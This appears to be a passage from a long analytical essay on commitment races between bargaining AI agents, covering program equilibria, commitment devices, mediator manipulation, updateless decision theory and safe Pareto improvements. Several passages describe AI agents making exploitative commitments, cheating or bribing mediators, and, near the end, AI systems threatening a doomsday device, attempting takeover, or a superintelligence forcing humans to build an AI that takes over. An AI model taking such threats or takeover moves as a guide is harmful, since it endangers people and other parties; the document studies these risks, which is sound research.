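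Agents can also punish refusal without a mediator, by submitting programs that read each other's code. *Robust program equilibrium* (Oesterheld, 2018) describes Tennenholtz's program equilibrium for the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which both players submit a program that cooperates with an exact copy of itself and defects against anything else. If either player submits a different program, the other's program defects, so neither can gain by switching.

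This solution works only if the programs are identical. If Bob's programmer writes the same policy in slightly different code, Alice's program defects. In *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer call such equilibria "very brittle" and study programs that run their opponents' programs instead of comparing the text. Two programs that behave the same way then receive the same treatment, which should prevent some accidental conflicts.

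*Voluntary Commitments Lead to Efficiency* (Kalai, Kalai and colleagues) generalises from programs to any device that can make a conditional commitment. In one example, a divorcing couple face a Prisoner's Dilemma. Each spouse can hire a flexible lawyer, who cooperates only with another flexible lawyer, or a tough one, who never cooperates. Each does best by hiring a flexible lawyer, whatever the other does.

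Conditional commitments can contradict each other. If two shops each promise to undercut the other's price by $50, no pair of prices satisfies both promises. Kalai and colleagues avoid this by making each device respond to the other device instead of to the other player's final action. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the sets of available devices and *S* is the set of possible pairs of actions, a response function *R*: *D*₁ × *D*₂ → *S* gives exactly one pair of actions for every pair of devices. A player can also decline to commit and choose an action directly. The other player's device can respond to this refusal, but not to the action chosen.

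According to the commitment folk theorem for two-player games, suitable devices can produce every feasible payoff that gives each player at least its security level, the lowest payoff to which the other player can hold it. In the construction used to prove this, each player names a lottery over outcomes, a random number and a fallback action. If both name the same lottery, the device adds the two numbers, drops the whole part of the sum and uses the rest to draw the outcome. Neither player can bias this draw by choosing its own number. If they name different lotteries, both play their fallback actions.

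In the running example, Alice can force Bob's payoff down to 30 units, but no lower, by locking in 70. Conditional commitments can therefore support any division that gives each agent between 30 and 70. They can also support wasteful outcomes, such as 44.3 units each. The theorem shows that an even split is possible, but gives the agents no reason to choose it over a split of 60 and 40.

Suppose they choose differently, with Alice's device naming a 60–40 split in her favour and Bob's naming the reverse. In Kalai and colleagues' construction, the fallback is the action that holds the other player to its security level, which here means locking in 70. Both agents lock in 70 and get −20 each. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that their construction needs "substantial coordination" to achieve anything better than this mutual punishment. They suggest that players could use a default agreement,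 such as one that maximises the sum of the payoffs. Maximising the sum wouldn't help here, because every division of the 100 units has the same sum.

The harsher fallback makes agents more cautious. Suppose each can insist on 55 units or stay flexible, as in the earlier race over mediators, but a clash now gives each of them −20 instead of 44.3. In the equilibrium where they randomise, each insists only one time in 14, and conflict occurs in about 0.5% of cases, down from 6.25%. Each agent's expected payoff rises from 45.6 to 49.6 units. These gains depend on both agents correctly estimating how often the other will insist. If both underestimate it, conflict becomes more frequent, and no direct bargaining follows a clash.

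### Reaching agreement without a third party

Private information is a further obstacle. One agent may be unable to verify a fact that matters to the agreement, and the other may have good reason not to disclose it. *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) gives the example of two countries disputing territory. The first does not know whether the second's army is strong. The second could prove its strength by admitting inspectors, but they would also discover a weak point that the first could attack. The second country therefore keeps them out, and the two may go to war even though both would prefer a settlement.

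DiGiovanni and Clifton give each player a device that can make disclosure conditional too. The second country could use its device to admit inspectors only if the first country's device ruled out exploiting what they found. If both devices meet the agreed conditions, the countries disclose their information and carry out the settlement. If one player submits a different device, the others punish that player without revealing their private information to it. With these devices, any efficient outcome that gives every player at least its security level can be an equilibrium outcome.

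Instead of a mediator, the devices need only a shared source of randomness, such as a natural event that everyone observes. To inspect each other's code safely, AI agents could place copies of themselves in a secure box that makes no strategic decisions. The copies would read each other's devices and report only the resulting actions and disclosures. If a copy tried to send out anything that another agent's device had refused to disclose, the box would delete its contents.

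DiGiovanni and Clifton also avoid the requirement for identical programs. Their program usually checks whether the other programs disclose and cooperate, but with a small probability ε it discloses and cooperates unconditionally. This prevents the programs from simulating each other forever. It also lets an agent gain by deviating, but by at most *u*((1 − ε)⁻² − 1), where *u* is the largest payoff available. If ε is 1% and *u* is 70 units, the gain is at most about 1.4 units.

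This arrangement has no third party, so an agent cannot escape it by refusing one. But the agent can still commit to a device that accepts only a favourable settlement. The model does not show what happens if an agent commits early, since the players submit their devices simultaneously. DiGiovanni and Clifton note that when several outcomes are efficient and arguably fair, agents will still need to coordinate on one or be flexible about which they accept. They also say that neither current AI systems nor human institutions are transparent enough to fully meet their assumptions.

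### Delaying when commitments become final

Another approach gives agents time to discover a clash before their commitments bind them. One proposal, published on an online forum, relies on a shared system for recording commitments, such as the Ethereum blockchain or a powerful international body. The system follows three basic rules:

1. Every commitment remains revocable for the same fixed period, which nobody can shorten.
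2. Before that period ends, the agent submits a coded decision to keep or revoke its commitment. It reveals the decision afterwards, and anyone who learns it early can cancel the commitment.
3. An agent can make its decision depend on another commitment only if the other one becomes final first.

The code in the second rule is a cryptographic hash, which fixes the decision without revealing it. The agent adds random data to the decision before hashing it, so nobody can discover the decision by hashing the few obvious possibilities and comparing the results.

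Suppose the period lasts one minute. Alice posts a demand for 70 after one second, and Bob posts his own after two seconds, before he has seen hers. Ordinarily they would fight. Under this protocol, Bob can decide to revoke his demand if Alice keeps hers. He then gets 30 instead of −20 if she keeps her demand, and 70 if she revokes it. Keeping his demand unconditionally would never get him more, because Alice cannot see his decision in time to react. Alice expects Bob to make the conditional decision, so she keeps her demand and gets 70.

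The protocol prevents the fight but rewards whoever posts first. Its author accepts this and aims to confine the race to the very beginning, so that speed doesn't matter afterwards. A fourth rule lets agents improve a hasty outcome. The first agent can make its decision depend on the second agent's later commitment, if the second agent allows it. In the author's version of Chicken, swerving costs Bob 20 in damaged paint. Instead of swerving, he offers to stop at the same time as Alice, declare her the winner and pay her 1. He then loses only 1, and she gets 11 instead of 10. The 100-unit example allows no similar improvement, because a 70–30 split wastes nothing.

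The author identifies several new races that the rules could start, and most of the finer details exist to prevent them:

- If agents could end the waiting period early, they would race to do so. Its length is therefore fixed.
- An agent might submit its coded decision immediately to suggest that it will not back down. The author would accept these decisions only after part of the period has passed.
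- Under the fourth rule, the first agent could reject offers until the last moment to obtain better terms. The author suggests deadlines for offers and a minimum wait before rejecting them, so that everyone knows which offer is the last.

Some problems remain open. Alice could announce her decision publicly and pay a trusted proxy to encode and submit it. If the proxy never disclosed the random data, nobody could prove the decision early enough to cancel her commitment, but Bob might still believe her. She might also stick to her demands even when she posted second, to build a reputation for ruthlessness so that others would give way in future. Anonymity would prevent this, but it would also remove the benefits of a good reputation.

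The protocol could also handle commitments about mediators. If both agents post a condition of 55 units, the second can revoke its condition whenever the first stands. They then get 55 and 45 instead of falling back to 44.3 each. But this works only if both agents make their commitments through the system. Alice could commit elsewhere, or commit to ignoring the system. The author considers adoption the hardest part of the proposal and suggests first persuading a few of the most important parties, then penalising commitments made elsewhere. The author also recommends starting early, since an agent that already knows it can commit more ruthlessly than the others will oppose the protocol.

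### Mediators and users who cheat

Blockchains already run commitment systems with large sums at stake, so they offer some evidence of how agents might try to manipulate a mediator. Block producers decide the order in which a blockchain carries out users' instructions, and *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices* (Sun, Stephenson and colleagues, 2023) describes them as mediators with interests of their own. They can read a pending trade, simulate its effects and insert a profitable trade of their own just before it. A mediator could abuse Alice and Bob's sealed instructions in a similar way if it could open them early.

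An agent may also bribe the mediator. In an example from Sun and colleagues, a mediator uses random signals to tell two drivers how to proceed at an intersection. A driver expects about 4.3 from honest signals but could get 7 by paying for a favourable one, so the mediator could earn about 2 each time. No single signal would prove that the mediator had cheated, because an honest one might have sent the same signal. The coin-tossing mediator that recommends a 70–30 split has the same weakness. Alice expects 50 from a fair toss and 70 from a fixed one, so she would pay up to 20 units to fix it. A mediator that always divides the resource evenly would be easier to check.

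Sun and colleagues suggest that an agent might also overload the network so that the mediator never receives the other agents' commitments. This would be especially dangerous with the tougher mediator described above. If Alice blocked Bob's message, the mediator would treat him as a refuser and lock in 70 for her. A mediator that held out for only 50 would give her no reason to block him.

They also cite experiments in which agents learned to propose contracts that gave the proposer almost all the gains from cooperation. Sun and colleagues expect agents to compete to set the terms if developers deploy such systems. This is close to a race over the mediator, but it is a prediction, and the experiments don't test commitments to refuse mediation.

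Cryptography can prevent some of this cheating by proving that a mediator followed its published program. Sun and colleagues reported in 2023 that such proofs were feasible for neural networks as large as GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, but made the networks 10 to 20 times slower to run. Most real systems instead monitored participants and penalised those they caught. That deters cheating only if the expected penalty exceeds the gain, and Sun and colleagues cite a case in which exploiting an imbalance between the two caused a $20 million loss.

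## Would updateless agents race over the mediator?

A mediator can punish refusal only once an agent has joined it, and a commitment protocol restrains only the agents that use it. Some decision theorists think a well-designed agent would need neither. If Bob's way of making decisions ensures that Alice gains nothing by committing to a 55-unit mediator before he does, she has no reason to hurry. Nor would she have a reason to rush to commit to bargaining rules, or to procedures for choosing between rules. On this view, premise 3 of the argument, that the other agent gives way, is false.

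### Choosing a policy before the information arrives

The reply relies on updateless decision theory, under which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it received its information. Soto (2024), in *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems*, explains this with the counterfactual mugging thought experiment. Someone tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, they ask you for $100; if it lands tails, they give you $1,000, but only if they predict that you would have paid after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying gains you nothing, but before the toss, committing to pay has an expected value of $450 (half of $1,000 minus half of $100).

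The best-known decision theories recommend making that commitment if you can, and keeping your $100 if you haven't made it. An updateless agent pays even if it never committed, because paying was part of the best policy according to its prior.

*Acausal Trade and the Ultimatum Game* applies the same reasoning to bargaining. Adam proposes a division of $100, and Becky either accepts it or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. An updateless agent acts as if it had chosen its commitments for both roles in advance. It might be tempted to offer one cent as Adam, or to reject anything below $99.99 as Becky. But its opponent has probably reasoned similarly, and if both make such commitments, both get nothing.

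Suppose Bob learns that Alice will accept only a mediator that guarantees her 55 units. If he considers only his remaining options, he accepts her condition, because it leaves him 45 units and he expects only 44.3 from direct bargaining. An updateless Bob asks which policy would have been best before he knew whether Alice would impose a condition. If Alice can predict that he would accept, she has a reason to impose it, and he gets 45 units. If she can predict that he would refuse, she has a reason not to, and he gets 50. He may therefore refuse, even though he now expects 0.7 units less from refusing than from accepting.

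Bob doesn't have to avoid learning about Alice to do this. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who developed an earlier theory of this kind, thinks an updateless agent can safely learn anything, because it responds to each fact as its earlier self would have wanted. An agent that instead protects itself by avoiding information is safe only while it remains ignorant.

### Refusing an unfair offer some of the time

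Yudkowsky thinks commitment races occur only between agents that respond foolishly to a counterpart that appears committed. He imagines dividing $10 with someone who demands $6 and threatens to leave them both with nothing otherwise. He considers $5 each to be fair, so he would accept with probability slightly below 5/6. The other player then expects slightly less than $5, and would have done at least as well by asking for a fair share. Making the demand earlier does not help, because the probability depends on the size of the demand, not its timing.

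Refusing every time would also deter the demand, but it would rule out any deal with someone who honestly believes that $6 is fair. Yudkowsky adds that he isn't locked into a conflict with people who ask for $6 and doesn't look for ways to hurt them in return. He refuses just often enough to make asking for the extra dollar unprofitable.

The same method works for mediators. Let *r* be the probability that Bob turns down a mediator that guarantees Alice 55 units. If he does, they bargain directly. Alice could have had 50 units from an even-handed mediator, so her condition is unprofitable if:

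55(1 − *r*) + 44.3*r* < 50

With the unrounded fallback of 310/7, this requires *r* to be greater than 7/15. To deter the original demand for 70 units, where refusal means conflict, Bob needs 70(1 − *r*) − 20*r* to be less than 50, so *r* must be greater than 2/9. The table also includes a milder condition of 52 units:

| What Alice insists on | How often Bob must refuse | Bob's loss from each refusal | Bob's average loss per demand |
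|---|---|---|---|
| A mediator that gives her 52 | More than 25.9% | 3.7 | 0.96 |
| A mediator that gives her 55 | More than 46.7% | 0.7 | 0.33 |
| 70 units or conflict | More than 22.2% | 50 | 11.1 |

Bob has to refuse the 55-unit mediator more often than the demand for 70 because refusal hurts Alice less. She loses 10.7 units when mediation fails, compared with 90 when they fight. But Bob also loses very little when mediation fails, so under this policy he loses an average of only a third of a unit each time he faces the condition. He gives up more to deter the milder condition because it leaves him with more to lose.

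Random refusal also reduces the harm from honest disagreements about fairness. In the earlier dispute, the Nash solution gave each agent 50 units, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution gave Alice 66.7 and Bob 33.3, and failure to agree left both with nothing. If Alice proposes the Kalai-Smorodinsky split and Bob considers an even split fair, he accepts with a probability just below 75%, so they fail to agree about a quarter of the time. If Bob proposes the even split and Alice thinks he deserves only 33.3 units, she accepts with a probability just below two-thirds, so they fail about a third of the time. These failures are a substantial loss, but much better than the certain war Kokotajlo imagined between sincere users of these two rules.

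*Game theory of "Nuclear Prisoner's Dilemma"* (2025) quotes a more general argument from Yudkowsky. A rational agent should do at least as well as a rock, he writes, because it could always behave like one. The exception is when another agent will accept a loss to punish it for its particular way of making decisions. A rock cannot respond to threats, so nobody gains by threatening it. An agent benefits from being able to respond to mutually beneficial offers, but not to threats.

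Alice's condition is hard to classify in these terms. Her mediator gives Bob 0.7 units more than direct bargaining would, so it looks like an offer that helps them both. But it gives him 5 units less than an even-handed mediator would, and Alice is withholding that fairer option to make him accept. Bob's policy therefore needs to specify which alternative to use as the baseline. If nobody has yet built an even-handed mediator, Alice can plausibly say that she isn't withholding anything.

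### When Alice would have insisted anyway

Bob's refusals deter Alice only if her choice depends on his policy. Suppose a fraction *s* of the agents he might meet predict his policy and insist on 55 units only if they expect to gain by it. The rest insist whatever he does. If Bob always gives way, both groups insist, and he gets 45 units. If he refuses at random just over 7/15 of the time, the first group accepts an even split, which gives him 50 units, and he averages 44.7 against the rest. Refusing at this rate is better for Bob than always giving way if *s* is greater than 1/16.

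In the original race to demand 70 units, giving way always leaves Bob with 30. Random refusal gets him 50 from responsive agents and about 18.9 from the others, so it is better only if the share of responsive agents, *s*, is greater than about 36% (5/14). In the race over mediators, Bob only has to believe that more than one in 16 of his counterparts would take his policy into account, so the updateless reply is much stronger there than against the original race.

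Alice can weaken this result by committing to lock in a demand for 70 if Bob turns down her 55-unit mediator. Bob can still deter her if, just over one time in 15, he refuses the mediator and fights, but he now loses 65 units each time he does so. The policy is then worthwhile only if more than 13/28 (about 46%) of his counterparts are responsive.

It's also unclear how Bob should estimate *s*. Alice's choice clearly depends on his policy if she simulates him accurately before choosing, but the connection is much harder to assess if she has only heard that agents like him tend to give way. *On Functional Decision Theory* finds a similar gap in a related theory by Yudkowsky and Soares, in which an agent considers what would happen if its decision procedure gave a different answer. A fixed procedure can give only one answer, so the agent may have to suppose something mathematically false, and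 Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate the probabilities of outcomes under that supposition. Soto notes that an agent using such a theory must start with beliefs about how one computation affects another, and that in Chicken those beliefs may lead it to commit without thinking further.

Alice might also try removing her own ability to reconsider before she meets Bob, so that his refusal can't influence her. A commenter on Lee's 2025 post, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, argued that this would not protect her, because refusing an unfair offer punishes the earlier decision to become unyielding, even if the agent that made the decision no longer exists in the same form. Alice could try to hide that history. But if many unyielding agents had started out as agents that wanted an unfair deal, others would come to suspect all unyielding agents, and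 hiding it would stop working.

The commenter also argued that Bob loses less by refusing than it seems. If his policy of refusing unfair offers discourages them, he rarely has to refuse one. The 0.7 units he loses by refusing should therefore count only in proportion to how often he has to do it.

Another defender of this approach says a driver should swerve to avoid a natural boulder in the road, but not an agent that made itself as unyielding as a boulder because drivers swerve. The same defender thinks a tenant should pay the rent, because the landlord would otherwise evict them to make room for someone who pays. The landlord has a use for the flat that doesn't depend on how tenants respond to threats.

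By this standard, Bob should be accommodating if a rule written for security prevents Alice from delegating to an outside program, but he should resist if her developers wrote the same rule to get better terms. The code might be identical in both cases, so he may need to know why they wrote it. Alice's developers could make this harder by sending a simple representative with no authority to negotiate.

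Lee originally thought that agents had no need to rush, and that agents simple enough to seem immovable posed little danger. Lee reasoned that such an agent would either be too unintelligent to have much power or be the creation of a cleverer agent whose decision others could resist.

Lee later found a flaw, which is that a resistant agent might add an exception to its policy. Bob could decide to give way to any agent that had made itself unyielding without foreseeing that he would give way. On Lee's account, this exception appears harmless, because it cannot have encouraged an agent that never considered it. It also saves Bob from some pointless clashes. But if most agents add the exception, agents that rush into crude commitments without knowing that this is a winning strategy will do well, and the race may return.

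Lee thought the commenter's argument might survive this problem. Even a very complex agent may make decisions using simple algorithms, and a simpler agent might be able to imagine some of those algorithms. Alice could then respond to Bob's policy even if she couldn't simulate him in detail. Lee was still less certain than before that commitment races end fairly.

The exception matters less in a race over mediators than in a race over demands. Giving way to an agent that insists on 55 units saves Bob only a third of a unit on average compared with refusing at random, while giving way to one that demands 70 saves him 11.1 units. If he has any doubt that Alice failed to foresee the exception, he has little reason to include it for mediators.

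### Updateless agents with different priors

An updateless agent follows the policy that looks best from its prior, but updatelessness doesn't determine what that prior should be. Soto argues that two updateless agents with different priors may therefore choose incompatible policies.

Suppose Alice believes that 60% of agents will give way if she insists on 55 units. Insisting then appears to be worth 50.7, slightly more than an even split. Bob believes one in five agents would take his policy into account, well above the one in 16 needed to make random refusal worthwhile. Both policies are sensible given their beliefs. When they meet, Alice insists and Bob turns down her mediator nearly half the time.

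To justify insisting, Alice needs to believe only that more than 8/15 of agents (about 53%) will give way. In the original race, she would demand 70 only if she believed that more than 7/9 (about 78%) would. Because agents lose little when mediation fails, both insisting and resisting are easier to justify. This strengthens the updateless reply for an agent in Bob's position, but it also makes a mistaken prior more likely to cause a clash.

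Soto accepts Yudkowsky's point that an updateless agent can learn freely. The difficulty is deciding in advance which facts should affect its actions. If Bob's actions depend on what Alice has committed to, he can avoid some conflicts, but he also gives her a way to influence him. He can't solve this by learning everything and then choosing what to ignore, because that choice would depend on what he had learned. According to Soto, no rule for deciding which facts to act on works well from every prior.

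A more moderate proposal is for agents to be updateless about observations but to let their own calculations change their decisions. A defender argues that this never discourages clear thinking, so agents would not rush to commit before thinking things through. Soto replies that the agents may not agree on where to draw the line between observation and calculation. Even if they did, some might still try to exploit those that respond to what they calculate. He would adopt the proposal if he were confident that everyone else would, but he doesn't think this is very likely.

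Yudkowsky suspects that highly intelligent agents who understood one another would find a way to avoid these outcomes. He developed timeless decision theory because he doubted that two such agents would have to defect against each other in a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Soto is less confident that intelligence will help. As a program gets better at Go, it becomes more likely to beat humans, but not copies of itself. Bargaining may be more like playing against a copy. More intelligent agents can find better ways to coordinate, but also better ways to take a larger share. Soto thinks they might still cooperate if each began with enough confidence that the others would do their part.

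Under the earlier proposal to choose from behind a veil of ignorance, agents with different priors would have to agree on a shared one. The proposal's critic argued that even an agreed veil might favour aggressive commitments. For example, suppose Alice values each unit above 50 three times as highly as Bob does. An agent equally likely to be either of them would prefer a mediator that gives Alice 55 units to one that splits the resource evenly.

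A defender of the veil replied that an aggressive commitment would be the best outcome in such a case. The critic disagreed and gave the example of an agent whose satisfaction grows exponentially with the number of paperclips in existence. The veil might require everyone else to give that agent all their resources. Most agents would object, so they would have a reason to reject the veil once they knew what they valued.

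Agents might instead accept that their commitments will sometimes clash and try to limit the damage. *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* gives an example, restated here with 100 units. Each agent commits to taking 51 units and letting the other keep at most 49. It destroys anything the other takes above 49, then destroys another half unit for every unit its own share ends up below 51. This leaves each agent with 47 units.

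Lee added the second punishment because reducing the other's share to 49 would not alone deter a greedy demand. An agent could demand 70, get all 70 against an opponent that asked for only 30, and still keep 49 against a tougher one. With both punishments, an agent loses more by making an excessive demand.

If both agents demand 50 + *e* units and otherwise follow the same rules, each gets 50 − 3*e*. If both demand 55, for example, each gets 35, which is less than the 44.3 they expect from direct bargaining. The scheme does better than direct bargaining only if each demands less than about 51.9 units. It may help agents whose ideas of a fair split are close, but it would make larger disagreements about the mediator more harmful.

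### Becoming updateless as an early commitment

Becoming updateless also helps an agent only if it happens early enough. Suppose Alice commits on Monday to a mediator that gives her 55 units and Bob 45. Bob learns of this and makes himself updateless on Tuesday, using his current beliefs as his prior. Those beliefs already include Alice's commitment, so his best policy under that prior is to accept the 45 units. To resist, he must judge policies from a prior that does not take her commitment into account.

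In theory, an updateless agent judges policies from beliefs that precede all its evidence. But an agent has to become updateless at some particular time, either when a developer builds it that way or when it changes itself. If agents expect that becoming updateless first is safest, they may race to do it. Kokotajlo's point that becoming updateless amounts to making many commitments at once also applies to commitments about mediators.

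*reframing lesswrong style decision theory as commitment* suggests that theories like Yudkowsky and Soares's don't really compete with causal or evidential decision theory, which judge actions by their effects or by what they are evidence for. The post proposes calling their subject "commitment theory". On this reading, Bob's policy of turning down 55-unit mediators is itself a meta-level commitment. The policy shows that some early commitments about mediators may be harmless, not that agents can avoid making them.

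Bob's policy is less dangerous than Alice's condition because he penalises demands for more than an even share. If both agents rush to adopt his policy and mean the same thing by an even share, they get 50 each. But Alice could adopt the same kind of policy with a different idea of what is fair, and then each would turn down some of the other's proposals as unfair.

Soto raises a related objection. Bob may think occasional refusals will persuade Alice to accept his idea of fairness. But she could commit to punishing any idea of fairness too far from her own. If she made this commitment without considering his policy, both agents would believe they were resisting exploitation.

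Agents that rush to become updateless may also fix their priors before they understand the situation. Soto gives the example of a frightened agent that has thought about commitment races for only three seconds. Bob might commit to refusing a broad class of mediators before learning about programs that two agents can run jointly.

Open-minded updatelessness is one way to avoid this. When an agent becomes aware of a possibility it had never considered, it asks what prior it should have started with had it known, and reassesses its commitments from that prior. Bob could therefore reconsider his refusal after learning about joint programs. But if he had already considered that Alice might insist on 55 units, he would not abandon his refusal merely because he learned that she had.

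Soto thinks this approach can identify partial commitments that look safe given what we know now, but that agents would still have to choose between learning and resisting influence. A defender replies that if an agent has a specific reason to think staying open-minded would harm it, the approach can itself recommend that it stop. Without such a reason, the defender considers it arbitrary to assume that staying open-minded would do more harm than good.

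Competition might eventually favour agents that are less updateless. Soto compares a strongly updateless agent to a gambler who maximises expected winnings without worrying about going broke. If it commits to an aggressive policy because it assigns a high prior probability to others giving way, it gains a lot if they do and suffers badly if they don't. An agent that keeps adapting avoids many of these disasters and might survive longer. But it might also lose most of its resources to agents that exploit its flexibility, so Soto leaves open which type would do better.

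### Whether AI systems would reason this way

Kokotajlo agrees that agents worthy of being called rational would probably handle commitment races well. He is less sure that developers will build such agents. Many experts today would give causal decision theory, evidential decision theory or Nash equilibrium as their account of rationality. Kokotajlo classes all three as consequentialist in his narrow sense, because an agent following them chooses the best response to what others have done. An AI developer might build in one of these theories deliberately. An AI could also pick one up early in its development and already be in a race by the time it could adopt something better.

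It is also unclear what the better theory would be. Wei Dai, who originated updateless decision theory, has worked on this problem on and off since 2009 and reports little progress. He says he does not know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even informally. He thinks every agent may just try to win commitment races as cleverly as it can, perhaps with some trading and cooperation along the way. Yudkowsky agreed that there is a basic structural problem he does not know how to solve. He had meant only to describe properties that a solution should have.

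Kokotajlo suspects that no simple algorithm of this kind performs well when many different agents interact over a long period, learn about one another and modify themselves. He suggests that most humans might do better than the best such algorithm, but hopes he is wrong. He proposes looking beyond such algorithms, for example by imagining an unusually wise person with excellent tools and plenty of time, and asking how that person's decisions could be improved.

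He also describes an agent that maximises expected utility but has a firm rule against being exploited. The agent would use a classifier to recognise exploitation and would avoid any action that the classifier flagged. Opponents might search for forms of exploitation that the classifier misses, and an overly sensitive classifier might block useful agreements. Bob's classifier would probably flag "55 units or no mediator", but it might not flag a request to use the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution, even if Alice chose that rule because it favoured her.

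A critic doubted that such a rule would be reliable. It works if potential exploiters respond to it, but they may use the same reasoning to adopt their own rule against compromising. They might also avoid updating their beliefs for fear of losing bargaining power. Kokotajlo replied that an agent that never gives in to threats cannot be exploited by them, but it may still be harmed, because others may carry out their threats even if doing so also harms them. The critic agreed and stressed that such harmful behaviour need not be foolish, since it can result from a commitment that looked worthwhile when the agent made it.

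Kokotajlo is still fairly optimistic, partly because the incentives change when fewer agents are consequentialists. An agent has a strong reason to commit aggressively if it expects everyone to give way. But if it expects many agents to have defences against exploitation, committing aggressively would mostly waste resources and start fights, and others might even unite against it in advance. He also expects AI systems to acquire some of these defences from their learning environment, since they won't start out as pure consequentialists unless someone designs them that way.

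If AI systems learn about bargaining from humans or defer to them, Dai sees no reason to expect them to bargain much better than humans do. Many people give in to threats, including empty ones, and governments often negotiate with terrorists. Most philosophers also seem to favour the causal approach in cases where someone has predicted an agent's choice, although AI safety researchers more often reject it.

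Kokotajlo answers that human societies mostly function despite these weaknesses. Most people would probably pay a ransom for a kidnapped relative, yet kidnapping is fairly rare because governments suppress it. Dai replies that exploitation could become much worse with advanced AI. Human exploiters must keep their victims alive and prevent them from rebelling, but a superintelligent exploiter could demand that its victims build an AI that serves it and let that AI take over. The kidnapping comparison also depends on a government with power over both sides, which Alice and Bob may not have.

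## Agents designed to cooperate over the choice of mediator

An agent that resists exploitation can still clash with another agent that has a different idea of fairness. Developers could let agents keep their demands but change what happens when those demands clash. Each agent would accept any outcome from a set of fallbacks that are better for both sides than a fight. Alice and Bob could then each demand a mediator that guarantees their own side 55 units, but their programs would look for a second option before giving up on mediation.

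### Keeping the demand and softening the clash

The formal version of this idea is the safe Pareto improvement, which leaves no party worse off whatever strategies they started with. Caspar Oesterheld proposed an early form of it in unpublished work in 2016, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. Oesterheld and Conitzer's *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* later gave a general definition and illustrated it with two countries that both want an oil-rich desert.

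Each country can demand the desert or refrain, with or without raising an army. Raising an army is always better for each country individually, but if two armed countries both demand the desert, they fight a devastating war. Each parliament leaves the decision to a commission that it trusts but whose choice it cannot predict. The parliaments can agree to change the commissions' instructions so that neither commission may raise an army, but each must treat a clash between unarmed demands as if it were as bad as war. Each country's new instructions take effect only if the other country issues matching ones.

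The new game has the same structure as the original, so Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions will play it the same way. The commissions make unarmed demands exactly when they would have made armed ones, but a clash no longer causes a war. Let Γ be the original game, Γˢ the game in the new instructions, and Π(Γ) the outcome when the commissions play Γ. If *u*ᵢ is the real payoff to country *i*, then Γˢ is a safe Pareto improvement on Γ when, with certainty, *u*ᵢ(Π(Γˢ)) ≥ *u*ᵢ(Π(Γ)) for both countries. The countries don't have to estimate the chance of war or agree on who deserves the desert.

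Alice's and Bob's developers could do the same by telling both agents to bargain as if a clash between demands for 70 still left each with −20 units, but to accept 0 each if a clash occurs. The agents would demand 70 as often as before, and a clash would leave each with 0 instead of −20.

### How a renegotiation program works

Agents that can read each other's programs can reach a similar result without separate representatives. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2024), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, describe a renegotiation program, which contains the program that the agent would otherwise have used, called its default. Suppose Alice's and Bob's defaults both demand 70. Alice's renegotiation program then works as follows:

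1. It checks whether Bob's program also renegotiates. If not, it runs her default and demands 70.
2. If Bob's program does renegotiate, Alice's works out what the two defaults would do to each other. Here they would fight, leaving each agent with −20.
3. It compares the improvement that Alice would propose on that outcome with the one that Bob would propose.
4. If both propose the same improvement, such as walking away with 0 each, it carries out Alice's part. Otherwise it runs her default, and the agents fight.

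DiGiovanni's *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda* (Center on Long-Term Risk, April 2026) gives another example, in which two AI systems negotiate over the values of a successor. One demands a 50% share for its own values, while the other demands 80% and will trigger a doomsday device if refused. Their renegotiation programs make the same two demands, but if these clash, both propose that each side attempt a takeover without any doomsday device. The systems still fight, but at least one of them might end up with a future it values.

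Alice risks little by adding renegotiation to her default program. If Bob's program doesn't renegotiate, hers runs its default. If both programs renegotiate but propose different improvements, both run their defaults. DiGiovanni and colleagues prove that each player can do at least as well with a renegotiation program as without one, as long as other programs don't treat the renegotiation program worse than they would treat its default.

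The defaults could also be conditions on a mediator. If Alice and Bob each insist on 55 units, they end up bargaining directly, which is worth 44.3 units to each. Their programs could instead both propose an even-handed mediator and get 50 each. But Alice's program might propose a mediator that gives her 54 units and Bob 46, which is also better for both than 44.3.

### Disagreement over which improvement to use

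Oesterheld and Conitzer call this the selection problem. In a variation on their desert example, each country has a second way of making an unarmed demand. If both use it, the first country annexes the desert peacefully. Both countries want to avoid war, but the first prefers a safe Pareto improvement that uses this new demand, while the second prefers the original improvement.

Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that a country can benefit without solving this problem. It can accept whatever improvement the other country proposes, as long as no further safe improvement is possible. In many cases, including this one, every such improvement is better for both sides than war. Oesterheld and Conitzer also suggest that players in symmetric games might naturally choose a symmetric improvement.

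Accepting any improvement on a fight is risky if the other agent can exploit this when choosing its demand. Suppose Bob knows that Alice will accept any such proposal. He can propose that after a clash he takes all 100 units and she gets 0, which is still better for her than the −20 she would get from a fight. A clash then gives Bob his best possible outcome, so he has an incentive to cause one.

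DiGiovanni and colleagues propose a more guarded approach, in which each program announces a set of outcomes it would accept after a clash, instead of just one. If the sets overlap, a rule that both programs share, called a selection function, picks an efficient outcome from the overlap. Otherwise, the programs run their defaults. An agent's set can depend on how the other agent chooses its own, because an outcome that would spare Alice a fight with one opponent might replace a better deal she would have reached with another.

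DiGiovanni and colleagues argue that the agents don't need to fight over the selection function, because they can reach any outcome available under one function by changing their sets under another. For instance, they could both narrow their sets to the single outcome they would have reached under the first function. They still have to use the same function, but this is more like agreeing on a programming language than dividing a resource. Their interests still conflict over which sets to choose.

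### The guaranteed minimum

The main result of DiGiovanni and colleagues is that, under certain assumptions, each agent will include enough outcomes in its set to secure a minimum payoff for both. They call this the Pareto meet minimum. If *E* is the set of efficient outcomes, agent *i*'s minimum is the lowest payoff that it gets in any of them:

*m*ᵢ = min *u*ᵢ(*a*), taken over every outcome *a* in *E*

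If Alice and Bob can divide the 100 units in any way, *E* contains every split that uses all of them. Alice's worst efficient outcome gives everything to Bob, so her minimum is 0, and likewise for Bob. If both demand 70, the guarantee therefore raises each agent's payoff from −20 to 0.

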